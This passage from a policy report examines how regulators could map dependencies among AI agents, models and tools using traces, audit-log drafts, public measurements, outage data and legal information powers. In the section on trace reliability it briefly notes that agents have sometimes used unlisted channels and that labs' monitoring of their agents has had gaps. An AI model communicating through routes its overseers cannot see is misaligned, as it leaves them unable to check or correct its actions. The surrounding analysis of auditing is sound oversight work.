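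Software records prompts and messages in traces only if someone turns that option on. In the earlier example of a business trip, a standard trace would show the assistant calling the booking agent, but not that its request left out the departure airport. Omitting prompts and messages keeps much personal data out of traces, but makes errors of meaning hard to find.

The AI fields are not yet stable. As of May 2026, OpenTelemetry marked them "Development", according to the database company Greptime (2026), which lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 renamed the provider field, 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and 1.41 split the span for calling an agent into two types, one for agents that run inside the caller's program and one for agents that run elsewhere. The AI conventions have since moved to a separate project (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*), where TrueFoundry describes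 them as still in development.

Renaming a field causes trouble because old software stays in use. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing software to keep the old names by default until the new ones are stable. Two agents could therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but record their provider in different fields, and a search of the new field would miss the agent still using the old one. Software can translate between the fields, but somebody has to write the translation rules. The monitoring company Honeycomb explains how to translate telemetry that doesn't follow the conventions, using as its example the coding agent Claude Code, which already fills in many of the standard fields.

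### A proposal for auditing agents across companies

An ordinary trace can show that V's agent hired T, but not whether anyone authorised the hire or what the customer asked for. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argues that logs, traces and access systems each capture part of this information, and that companies have no common way to combine it.

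*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to audit how agents delegate and interact. Kühlewind and Birkholz published it on 7 September as an internet draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user has no way to tell which agent made the mistake.

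Under the proposal, each participant records its own part:

| Participant | What it records | A possible record for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| User | Requests, approvals and refusals | Asked for a cheap fare |
| User's agent | Its actions and the authority it passes on | Asked the agency for a cheap fare |
| Agency's agent | The same | Asked the airline for business class |
| Airline's service | The request as it arrived, and the result | Received and filled a business-class request |

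With these records, an auditor could see that the request for a cheap fare became a request for business class at the agency. The airline's record shows the request that arrived, whatever the agency's agent later reports, so it serves as a check, just as the second report of a swap does.

Each request carries a shared context that links the records. This context contains a trace identifier, a reference to the previous event, and the identities of whoever is acting and whoever they are acting for. Existing trace standards cover only the first two.

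Records kept separately from the action records show how permissions change over time. If a user gave an agent permission at 10:02 to edit a calendar, but the agent had added a meeting at 10:01, the auditor would know that it had acted without permission. For a dependency map, the permission records would supply dated lists of what each agent was allowed to do, and the action records would show what it did.

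The proposal includes two optional safeguards against false records. The first, attestation, attaches signed evidence of where a record came from. In its weakest form, the agent's operator signs the record. In its strongest form, an outside service checks evidence of what software was running and how it was configured. The second safeguard is a tamper-evident log that lets companies add entries but not change or remove them. The log issues a receipt for each entry, so a company cannot later deny that the record existed or replace it. To protect private conversations, a company can log only a record's hash and keep the content elsewhere.

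Neither safeguard helps if nobody made a record. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. They designed it for investigations after the event and leave live monitoring out of scope, so it would do little to help a regulator during an outage.

The proposal has no official standing yet because it is an individual draft that no IETF group has adopted. It expires on 11 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. In May 2026, before publishing this version, Kühlewind asked for a "Birds of a Feather" session to discuss the work and form a group for it. IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes such a session as an initial discussion of a topic. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

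Flanagan reports that a session took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF agenda set aside 90 minutes, a third of them for open discussion of what a group should cover, and ruled out presentations of draft solutions. The participants were therefore still deciding what problem to work on, and a finished standard is probably years away.

The draft relies heavily on OAuth, the standard for limited account access. Sweeney, an engineer, had already asked on a mailing list for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies, simple keys or a company's own login codes instead. If T accepted only a simple key, V could not use an OAuth token to pass the shared context to it.

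### How reliable would traces be as evidence?

Most gaps would be between companies. In the five-span example, firm 3 holds span A, V holds B, C and D, and T's operator holds E. Nobody has the whole graph unless all three share their records under the same trace identifier.

Companies may have good reason not to pass on that identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that it can reveal the rough size of a task to outsiders, and that the rest of the context can reveal who took part. They suggest that a company replace the list of earlier participants with a code that only that company can translate. A regulator could then ask V for the translation. If V deleted the identifiers instead, the regulator would have to match spans D and E by time, which would be practically impossible if T handled thousands of requests a minute.

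Sampling leaves another gap in the map. Storing every trace is expensive, so companies often keep a random share. If a company keeps 1% of its traces, the chance of recording a dependency that appears in k separate tasks is 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

| Tasks that used the dependency | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The chance of catching T depends on how many tasks involve a call to T, because the company keeps or drops each trace as a whole. If V's agent called T ten times in one task, the chance would still be only 1%.

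Combining samples from many firms can show a regulator that a tool is in use without identifying most of the firms that use it. Suppose 50 firms each use a tool in ten tasks, and each firm reports a random 1% of its tasks. The chance that at least one of those 500 tasks is sampled is over 99%, but on average the samples would identify only about five of the 50 firms.

Companies also often decide at the start of a task whether to keep its trace, before anyone knows whether the task will fail or which model will answer. A 1% sample chosen this way keeps only about 1% of failures. Some systems wait until the task has finished and keep every failure, but that would still miss most of the successful tasks in which V used N.

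A company can avoid the problem by updating its list of dependencies from every span before it discards any traces. The list needs only one row per dependency, so it stays small even if the agent makes millions of calls.

The same list would also preserve evidence after traces are deleted. Engineers mainly need traces to fix recent faults, so a company may delete them after a couple of weeks. Suppose V keeps them for 14 days, and on 20 June someone discovers that N gave harmful answers on 4 June. V's oldest traces are from 6 June, so its evidence of the switch to N is gone. A row in the list with the dates of N's first and last use would have preserved it.

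Traces also cover only the routes that someone has set up to record. Agents have sometimes used channels that nobody had listed, and AI laboratories' own monitoring of their agents has had gaps. A missing arrow in the graph is therefore much weaker evidence that two systems are unconnected than an arrow is that they are connected. A regulator should compare the traces with records from elsewhere, such as model providers' customer lists.

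### Summaries, direct feeds and access on request

A regulator could get this information in three ways.

| Method | What the regulator receives | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries computed by firms | Arrows with counts and dates | Keeping the map current | Hides errors in the firm's calculation |
| Direct feed | Every span, soon after it happens | Following an outage as it spreads | Volume and mixed formats |
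| Access on request | Chosen traces | Explaining a particular error | The regulator must know whom to ask |

To produce a summary, V's software would read each span before sampling, translate old field names, and replace server addresses with company identifiers. It would then add the call to the right row. For the hour from 10 to 11 a.m. on 4 June, V might report:

| Called side | Responding model | Calls | Failed | First ever use |
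|---|---|---|---|---|
| M's developer | None | 60 | 60 | 1 May |
| N's developer | N-2 | 3,100 | 4 | 4 June |
| T's operator | Unknown | 12 | 0 | 4 June |

These three rows would show the regulator that M had failed, that V had switched to N, and that V had a new supplier whose model V could not name. An hourly summary could arrive during the outage, while a daily one would come too late to help but would still record the dates.

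The summary could also contain errors that its readers cannot see. If V's software still recorded N's answers under "openai", because V reaches N through a connection in OpenAI's format, every row for N would name the wrong company. The regulator could guard against this by asking for all the traces from one randomly chosen hour and recalculating the summary. V would have to keep complete traces long enough to meet such a request, since a 1% sample could not confirm the rare arrows.

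With a direct feed, the regulator would not depend on V's calculation and could ask questions that nobody had planned for. But the feed would contain only what V's software records, and it would not close the gaps at company borders. In the earlier example of a million agents, the regulator would also receive at least 100 million spans a day, in formats that still change from one release to the next. A feed makes more sense as a temporary measure during a serious incident, from a few large providers whose formats the regulator has already tested.

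Access on request takes the least work until something goes wrong, and it suits cases like the mistaken flight booking. It would be a poor way to find the firms exposed to N, because the regulator would not know that V had ever used N.

The hourly summaries suggested earlier, backed by full records at the firms, would probably work best alongside a declared list filed in advance. The regulator would compare the summaries with the list and ask about anything undeclared. It should be slow to punish a firm just for using an undeclared tool. If every undeclared tool brought a fine, V could protect itself by declaring all 200 tools in the registry, and the declared list would become as uninformative as the permitted one.

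## How much can outsiders measure without mandatory reporting?

Firms keep their telemetry private unless a law or an agreement gives outsiders access. Researchers without that access have still mapped part of the agent market, using company documents, public software repositories, internet scans and outage reports. These sources are good for identifying the most important suppliers, but not for finding out which firms depend on them.

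### Thirty agents, from public documents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent agents, selected from 95 candidates found with AI research tools. Each agent had to be able to carry out general tasks with little supervision, be available to the public, and need no programming to set up. It also needed some sign of importance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. These rules excluded agents that companies build for their own use and specialist agents, such as those that only write code.

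Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. The fields include the developer, the underlying model, the tools, the safety tests and how the agent identifies itself to websites. The researchers relied on public information and found none for 227 of the fields. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About 23% responded, but only 4 of 30 offered substantive comments.

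The Index's most important finding for a dependency map, though slightly overstated, is that almost all of the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The Index also reports that Chinese developers run their own models, and five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China. If all five run on Chinese models, at most 25 of the 30 (83%) rely on the three families. That count includes agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which don't depend on another company's model. Nine agents let customers choose between providers, so the Index can't show which model a particular customer uses.

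### 177,000 tools

Agents' tools leave a larger public record. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected MCP servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 were real servers with clearly described tools, and together they offered 177,436 tools.

An AI model sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending a payment. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning checked samples and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

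| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Servers with payment functions | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI-written code | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Downloads were also concentrated on both download sites in the study. The top 13 servers on NPM received 79% of its downloads, and the top 13 on PyPI received 43%. A regulator looking for widely shared tools could therefore start with a short list of servers.

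But Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. Downloads also measure installations rather than calls. A firm that installs a tool once and calls it a million times adds one download, while a test system that reinstalls the tool every night adds 365 a year. Download figures miss tools that run on their maker's computers and the unpublished tools that firms write for themselves. Smithery's usage counts put the share of IT tools at about 80% rather than 90%, which suggests that downloads overstate use by programmers.

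The method's main advantage is speed. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. The UK AI Security Institute, where Stein works, developed the monitor with the Bank of England. Stein warns that the monitor will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed.

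### Scanning for tool servers

Scanners can find some of the servers that downloads miss. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched two databases of internet-connected machines and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one the message that an agent uses to open a connection, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of these at random, and 99 were real MCP servers.

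Researchers tested 119 servers in depth and found that 81 (68%) connected onward to another service, such as a user's account elsewhere. An agent's deployer might not know about these indirect dependencies. The rate may not apply to other servers, because the researchers tested only those that let an agent's software register itself automatically and whose sign-in process they could complete.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) repeated a scan four times in July 2026 and confirmed 640 different servers. The security company Censys had estimated more than 21,000 in May. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Some of that turnover may come from the scanner, since the number of confirmed servers had jumped from 140 to 464 in the previous three days.

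The earlier formula for estimating unseen interactions gives a poor answer here. The scan on 24 July found 296 servers, and 271 of them had also appeared on 21 July, so the estimated total is

464 × 296 / 271 = 507.

That is fewer than the 640 servers Padilla found. Many servers had appeared or disappeared between scans, and both scans started from the same 11 sources, so they would tend to miss the same servers.

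### Records that companies leave behind

A scan finds a tool but not the firms that use it, though some of those links appear in companies' privacy documents. Under EU data protection law, a supplier that handles personal data for its customers must tell them which other companies it passes the data to. Many suppliers publish a list of these companies, called subprocessors. In the six-agent example, vendor V's list might name M's developer. But if V reached M through a cloud company, the list might name only the cloud company. It might also include suppliers that V uses for a different product.

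Domain-name records can help with the other end of the chain. To prove to a software supplier that it owns its web address, a company often adds a short public record that names the supplier. If firm 3's record named V, that would suggest the firm has, or once had, an account with V, but it would not show that the firm runs V's agent.

Traffic is harder to observe. V's calls to M pass between two companies' computers, out of public view. A website's operator can see visiting agents only if it can recognise them. According to Staufer and colleagues, seven of the 30 agents publish stable details that a website can check, and six deliberately look like an ordinary Chrome browser.

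For open-weight models, Hugging Face publishes download counts and often the name of the model each was built from. Researchers can use these names to find the public descendants of a faulty model. Erfan and colleagues' lists for 97,940 models, described earlier, show that records can practically be collected on this scale. However, developers enter the parent model's name themselves, and a firm that adapts a model privately leaves no record.

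### Usage at a model-routing service

OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to more than 400 models, so it can count how much each model is used. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, measured this use in tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter.

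That seems to conflict with the Index, in which closed models dominate. But the Index gives each prominent product equal weight, while OpenRouter's figures give most weight to heavy users, many of them programmers or people using chatbots for role-play.

Neither describes the whole market. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses 380 trillion tokens of OpenRouter data and estimates that the service handles about 2% of the world's AI use. If open-weight models account for a third of that 2%, they have about 0.7% of world use through OpenRouter, plus an unknown share of the other 98%. Their total share could therefore be anywhere from 0.7% to 98.7%. Narrowing the range requires assuming that other users resemble OpenRouter's, but Borri and colleagues think its data probably contains too many developers.

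The service is more useful for studying whether customers could switch providers. About 70% of accounts use at least two, but that doesn't mean most have a backup. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that most firms concentrate their use on one model, and that using several looks more like experimentation than lasting reliance. A firm that has briefly tried a second model can't necessarily run its agent on it when its main model fails.

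### When services fail together

Outages can reveal dependencies that nobody has published. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software providers between January 2025 and October 2026. The companies' status reports were little help because 95% gave no root cause. Of the disruptions at AI developers that had a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud provider.

A researcher can look for shared causes without those explanations. Suppose two services are each down for 1% of hours. If their failures are independent, both should be down together in

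0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of hours.

By chance, they would be down together for less than an hour a year. If they are actually down together in 0.5% of hours, or about 44 hours a year, that is 50 times the rate expected by chance.

Both services could use the same cloud company, one could depend on the other, or customers leaving the first could overload the second. The overlap alone doesn't show which of these is happening, but it does make busy periods an unlikely explanation. Suppose both services fail only in the busiest quarter of hours, and each is down for 4% of that time. By chance, both would be down together in 0.16% of busy hours, or 0.04% of all hours, far below 0.5%.

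The researcher should count separate incidents as well as hours, since all 44 hours could come from a single bad weekend. The researcher should also check whether the services failed together or one after the other, because a cloud failure would probably hit both at once, while an overload would follow the first failure.

Real services can fail often enough to make the test less decisive. In Wu's data, disruptions lasting between one hour and one day totaled 887 hours at OpenAI and 838 at Anthropic, out of about 16,000. That is roughly 5.5% and 5.2% of the time, or slightly less if some incidents at the same company overlapped. If the two companies' disruptions were independent, both would be disrupted at once in about 0.3% of hours, so a figure of 0.5% would be weak evidence of a shared cause.

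Outages can also show who depends on a service, if outsiders can watch its users. Wu tested this with automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. When OpenAI had an outage, traders released new trading programs at 68% of the usual rate. During outages at any of the AI developers studied, existing programs made one common type of trade at 99% of the usual rate. The traders therefore seem to use AI to write their programs but not to run them. Few other markets publish enough data to repeat this test.

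### How the methods compare

| Method | Coverage | Freshness | Indirect dependencies | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of agents | Prominent public products | About yearly | Model behind each product | Developers choose what to publish |
| Tool downloads | Public, downloadable tools | Monthly | None | Easy to inflate with a script |
| Subprocessor lists | Suppliers that receive personal data | When the company updates them | One step per list | Vague entries can hide a supplier |
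| Domain-name records | Some business accounts | Daily, but old records remain | Few | Easy to remove |
| Server scans | Tools open to the internet | Days | Some onward connections | Easy to block or fill with decoys |
| Model derivation records | Public models | Daily | Parent models | Developers can omit the parent |
| Routing data | One service's customers | Daily | Few | Heavy users can distort shares |
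| Outage records | Providers that report failures | Hours | Possible shared causes | Companies can leave incidents out |

The outage method is the only one that can uncover a link no company has disclosed, but it can't be used until something fails. If two services share a cloud and neither discloses it, they will look independent until that cloud fails.

### Is outside measurement enough?

Supporters can point out that these studies are cheap and need no new law. A small academic team compiled the Index, and one researcher led the study of 177,000 tools. Such studies can also be quicker than official surveys, which no authority in the FSB's study ran more than once a year. When a market is very concentrated, even a small sample will show it. If five of every six agents depended on M, a random sample of 30 would usually estimate M's share to within about 13 percentage points. The Index is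 not a random sample, but its result is so lopsided that a regulator could sensibly start with GPT, Claude and Gemini.

The case against relying on outside measurement is that some of the relevant information never becomes public. A bank's internal agent could move more money than all 30 agents in the Index and appear in none of these sources. Download counts don't show how heavily anyone uses a tool. Outsiders also can't measure what it would cost a firm to switch suppliers, which is one of the FSB's proposed indicators.

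In the six-agent example, an outsider might well learn from V's subprocessor list that V relies on M, but would have much more trouble learning that firms 3, 4 and 5 buy from V. A register of contracts would show those purchases more readily than V's reliance on M. Outsiders can therefore measure enough to choose which suppliers to examine first, but a regulator still needs reports from deployers to know whom to call during an outage.

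### Checking mandatory reports from outside

If reporting becomes compulsory, a regulator could use the same methods to test whether the reports are true. It could compare V's reported suppliers with V's subprocessor list and ask about any that appear only on the list. It could also scan reporting firms' web addresses for tool servers missing from their reports. With turnover as high as Padilla found, it would need to scan on the date the reports describe.

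Outsiders could use outages to test claims about backups. If V reports that it can switch from M to N within minutes, but its agent goes down in four of M's next five outages, then either the backup doesn't work or V and M share another weak point. V should have to explain which.

These checks would work best if companies did not know which one to expect. If regulators fined V whenever its subprocessor list and its report disagreed, V could make the public list vaguer, and researchers would lose a useful source. Regulators would do better to treat a mismatch as a reason to ask questions. Outsiders can ask questions too, but companies can ignore them, as most did when the Index's researchers wrote.

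## Who has the legal power to demand this information?

A company can ignore a researcher's questions, but not a regulator's if the law backs them. Some laws let a regulator demand records that a company already holds. Others let it require companies to create records and report them regularly, which a dependency map needs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm that monitors its AI closely produces evidence a regulator can use against it. A firm with no duty to keep records may therefore prefer not to monitor its AI closely.

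No single authority in the EU, the US or the UK has both powers over every company in a chain of agents. What an authority can demand depends mostly on whom it asks.

### Financial firms

Supervisors can demand the most from financial firms. Under DORA, an EU bank must hand over its register of technology contracts on request, along with any other information about them that its supervisor needs. For services that support a critical function, the bank's contract must also let the supervisor inspect the supplier. If a bank rated vendor V's agent as supporting a critical function, the bank's supervisor could examine V's records, even though V is not a financial firm.

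EU overseers can demand contracts, incident reports and details of subcontractors from the 19 suppliers designated as critical. A supplier that refuses faces penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

The US Congress created the Office of Financial Research in 2010 to collect data on threats to financial stability. The office can require regular reports from any financial company and enforce its requests by subpoena, but it must first check whether another regulator already has the data. In 2024, it issued a rule requiring daily reports on certain repos that firms arrange directly with each other. The office could use the same power to make banks name their agents' suppliers, if it could connect the question to financial stability. It could not send the question to V or to the developer of model M, because neither is a financial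 company.

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets bank supervisors examine a company that does certain work for a bank as if the bank did the work itself. The bank must report the arrangement within 30 days. The Act covers bookkeeping, data processing and similar tasks, so V could argue that answering customers falls outside it. The SEC and the CFTC can inspect the records of the brokers, exchanges and dealers they regulate. To get records from an outside supplier, they would usually need a subpoena in a formal investigation.

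The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has a more useful power. It can demand information relevant to financial stability from companies that provide services to the firms it supervises, so it could ask V which model its agent uses. It would find it harder to get information from M's developer unless the developer also served a bank directly or the Treasury designated the developer a critical third party. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of the year.

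### Other deployers

Outside finance, the EU's AI Act has the most detailed record-keeping rules for companies that use AI. Most of these rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A high-risk system must log events automatically, and its provider (the company that puts it on the market) and its deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

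In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, published on EUR-Lex, its official law site, to postpone the core rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards had appeared by then.

| Duty | Who has it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
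| Agree in writing what information suppliers will give | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | The same dates |
| Register systems and report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Answer the Commission's requests | Providers of general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The third row is misleading on its own because the postponed rules include the test that decides which systems are high-risk. The duties to register systems and report incidents probably have little effect until that test applies.

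Even then, the database will be a poor source for a dependency map, because its entries describe a system's purpose and where it is on sale but have no field for the supplier of the underlying model. The Act also specifies what the logs are for, such as spotting risks, but does not require them to list every outside service a system calls.

A retailer's customer service agent would not usually count as high-risk. National authorities could still use a general product safety power to demand information about a product's supply chain. This is probably the closest the AI Act comes to a power to ask V about M. But the information must be relevant to whether a product complies with the law, and who would be affected if M failed is not a question about compliance. Many countries were also slow to set up their authorities. By March 2026, more than seven months after the deadline, only eight member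 states had told the Commission which body would act as their contact point, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026).

No US federal agency supervises AI deployers in general. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order most companies, though not banks, to file special reports, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024, it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships. It could similarly order retailers to report on their AI agents, but it has used this power for occasional studies rather than to maintain a permanent register.

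Texas has a narrower power. Since January 2026, its attorney general has been able to demand a description of an AI system's purpose, data, safeguards and known limits after receiving a complaint about it. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its authorities would have to rely on laws covering particular subjects, such as competition or data protection.

### Incidents with more than one cause

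Incident reports could reveal dependencies that nobody thought to declare. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, covers the duty to report these incidents. One aim is an early warning system that would let authorities identify harmful patterns.

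*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the EU's draft guidance assumes a single system causes each incident. It cites German fuel stations, where pricing algorithms pushed up prices by reacting to each other. It calls for the guidance to cover interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events, and for a way for users and researchers to report incidents.

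They describe the guidelines as binding from August 2026, but guidance explains how the Commission reads a law and does not change the law. The word "indirectly" could also cover incidents with several causes. The practical problem is that each provider reports on its own system. Suppose a forecasting agent sends a wrong figure to a power company's control agent, which then cuts off a town. The two agents' providers might report to authorities in different countries, and without a shared code, nobody might notice that the reports describe the same event. A trace identifier on the form would help in that case, but not with the fuel prices, because each algorithm may have worked as its owner intended, leaving no obvious malfunction to report.

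Banks report most incidents under other EU law. Where that law already imposes equivalent reporting duties, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of such a breach. If M failed and stopped agents at both a bank and a hospital, the bank would report to its financial supervisor under DORA, and any report on the hospital's agent would go to a different authority.

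### Model providers

The European Commission can demand the technical documents that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to check their compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Commission's AI Office test a model itself, with access through the provider's interface or source code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that providers that break the rules have risked fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026.

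The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office asked some leading developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

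Nothing in these accounts suggests that the AI Office asked for customer lists. The required documents cover how a provider distributes its model, not who buys it, so the Commission would have to show that it needed the names to check compliance. Its case would be strongest for the most capable models, whose providers must assess the "systemic" risks those models create. M's developer could hardly judge the harm from a fault in M without knowing who relied on it. Nobody seems to have tested that argument. Providers of these models must also report serious incidents, and the Commission published a form for this in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

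The July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office stronger powers over systems that run on their provider's own model. The Office can inspect offices, order a company to preserve data and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The preservation orders could be valuable because companies may delete traces after a couple of weeks. But V's agent runs on another company's model, so V and its customers remain under national supervision. The AI Office's strongest powers therefore usually do not cover dependencies between companies.

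The US government briefly had a reporting system for the largest models. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies needed for national defence. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the models from theft and the results of safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the proposal became final. Existing law can therefore support reporting by developers, but a new president can easily end a system that rests on an executive order. The reports covered how developers made their models rather than who their customers were, so they would not have shown that V used M.

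Since January 2026, California law has required developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to list the businesses that use their models.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three broader proposals that members of Congress put forward in late 2026, none of which is law. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up government evaluations of advanced models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases one, so developers would presumably have to submit evidence in advance. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI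 companies. Evaluations measure what a model can do and don't identify who depends on it. Evaluators inside a company might be able to see customer records, but only if their legal mandate covered those records.

In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand information.

### China's filing system

China comes closest to recording the link between an application and its model. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Each filing includes the type of algorithm and the company's own assessment of its safety. In 2023, China extended the system to generative AI services.

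An application that calls a model already on file goes through a simpler registration with a local office. It must also display the model's name and filing number to its users. If V offered its agent to the public in China, anyone could therefore learn that it ran on M. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 105 applications had registered locally.

These filings are mainly used to control online content. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt services that are not open to the public, so a bank's internal agent would not appear in them. A registered model name also does not show which version answered a request.

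### Tool makers and foreign suppliers

Authorities have the least power over companies that make tools. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the provider of a listed high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its models, tools and other components, specifying what information and technical access each supplier will give. An authority could then ask the provider for these agreements, and a provider or supplier that failed to make one could face a fine. The rule exempts free, open-source tools, which many agents use. It is also hard to apply to an agent that picks a parcel-tracking tool from a registry during a task, because the provider may not know the supplier in advance.

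A foreign company may be subject to a law but still hard to reach. The AI Act applies to foreign providers that sell in the EU, and a foreign provider of a general-purpose model must usually appoint a representative there to answer the Commission. DORA goes further by barring financial firms from using a foreign supplier designated as critical unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated. A small foreign tool maker may have neither a representative nor a subsidiary, in which case the authority would have to ask the deployer for the information.

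### What limits these powers

An authority can only ask for information that serves the purpose of its law. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice cancelled the European Commission's demand for information from HeidelbergCement because the Commission had explained the suspected offence too vaguely. US courts give agencies more latitude: in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to demand reports just to check that a company was obeying the law, as long as the request was within the agency's authority, clear enough and reasonably relevant.

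A regulator's legal purpose can limit how it uses data as well as what it collects. Under the July 2026 amendment, the AI Office may use information it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. It could not simply pass a developer's customer list to the European Central Bank for a study of financial stability.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US agency that wants the same information from ten or more people or companies must also invite public comments for 60 days, then seek approval from the White House budget office while the public gets another 30 days to comment. Nobody can be punished for ignoring a request that lacks approval. An agency could send questions to nine companies without this process, but the rules presume that a survey of most of an industry counts as ten, even if the industry has fewer than ten companies. Investigations of particular companies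 are exempt, and agencies can use a faster procedure in emergencies.

The same rules would apply if an agency made V tell its customers about M. In *Dole v. United Steelworkers* (1990), the Supreme Court decided that the Act did not cover information companies had to give to third parties, but Congress amended the Act in 1995 to cover it.

Companies may also object that a reporting rule forces them to speak, which the US Constitution restricts. The closest case concerned an SEC supply-chain rule that required companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had funded war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that companies could not be required to describe products as not "found to be DRC conflict free", because it saw this as a forced moral judgment. It left most of the other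 reporting duties in place.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which involved reports to a state authority, another appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies explain how they defined categories such as hate speech. A dependency report should be much safer because naming a supplier or a model version is a plain statement of fact, but a form that asked V whether M was "trustworthy" would invite a legal challenge.

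Trade secrets limit what an authority may publish more than what it may demand. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the US government disclosing data the company had submitted to get its products approved. The Supreme Court held that disclosure could amount to taking the company's property if the government had promised to keep the data secret, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the government might disclose it. An authority should therefore decide what it will publish before it collects anything. In *AKZO Chemie v. Commission* (1986), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must have a chance to go to court before the European Commission shows the company's business secrets to a competitor.

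### The six-agent example

Suppose firms 3, 4 and 5 are banks that use V's agent, while firms 1, 2 and 6 are retailers. Suppose also that no authority has designated V or either model's developer as critical, and that none of the agents is high-risk. The table shows what authorities could demand in December 2026. They routinely collect only what the first row describes, and no entry guarantees that they would get the model version or the dates of use.

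| Link | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks 3, 4 and 5 use V | From the banks, under DORA | From the banks, through their supervisors or the Office of Financial Research | From the banks or V |
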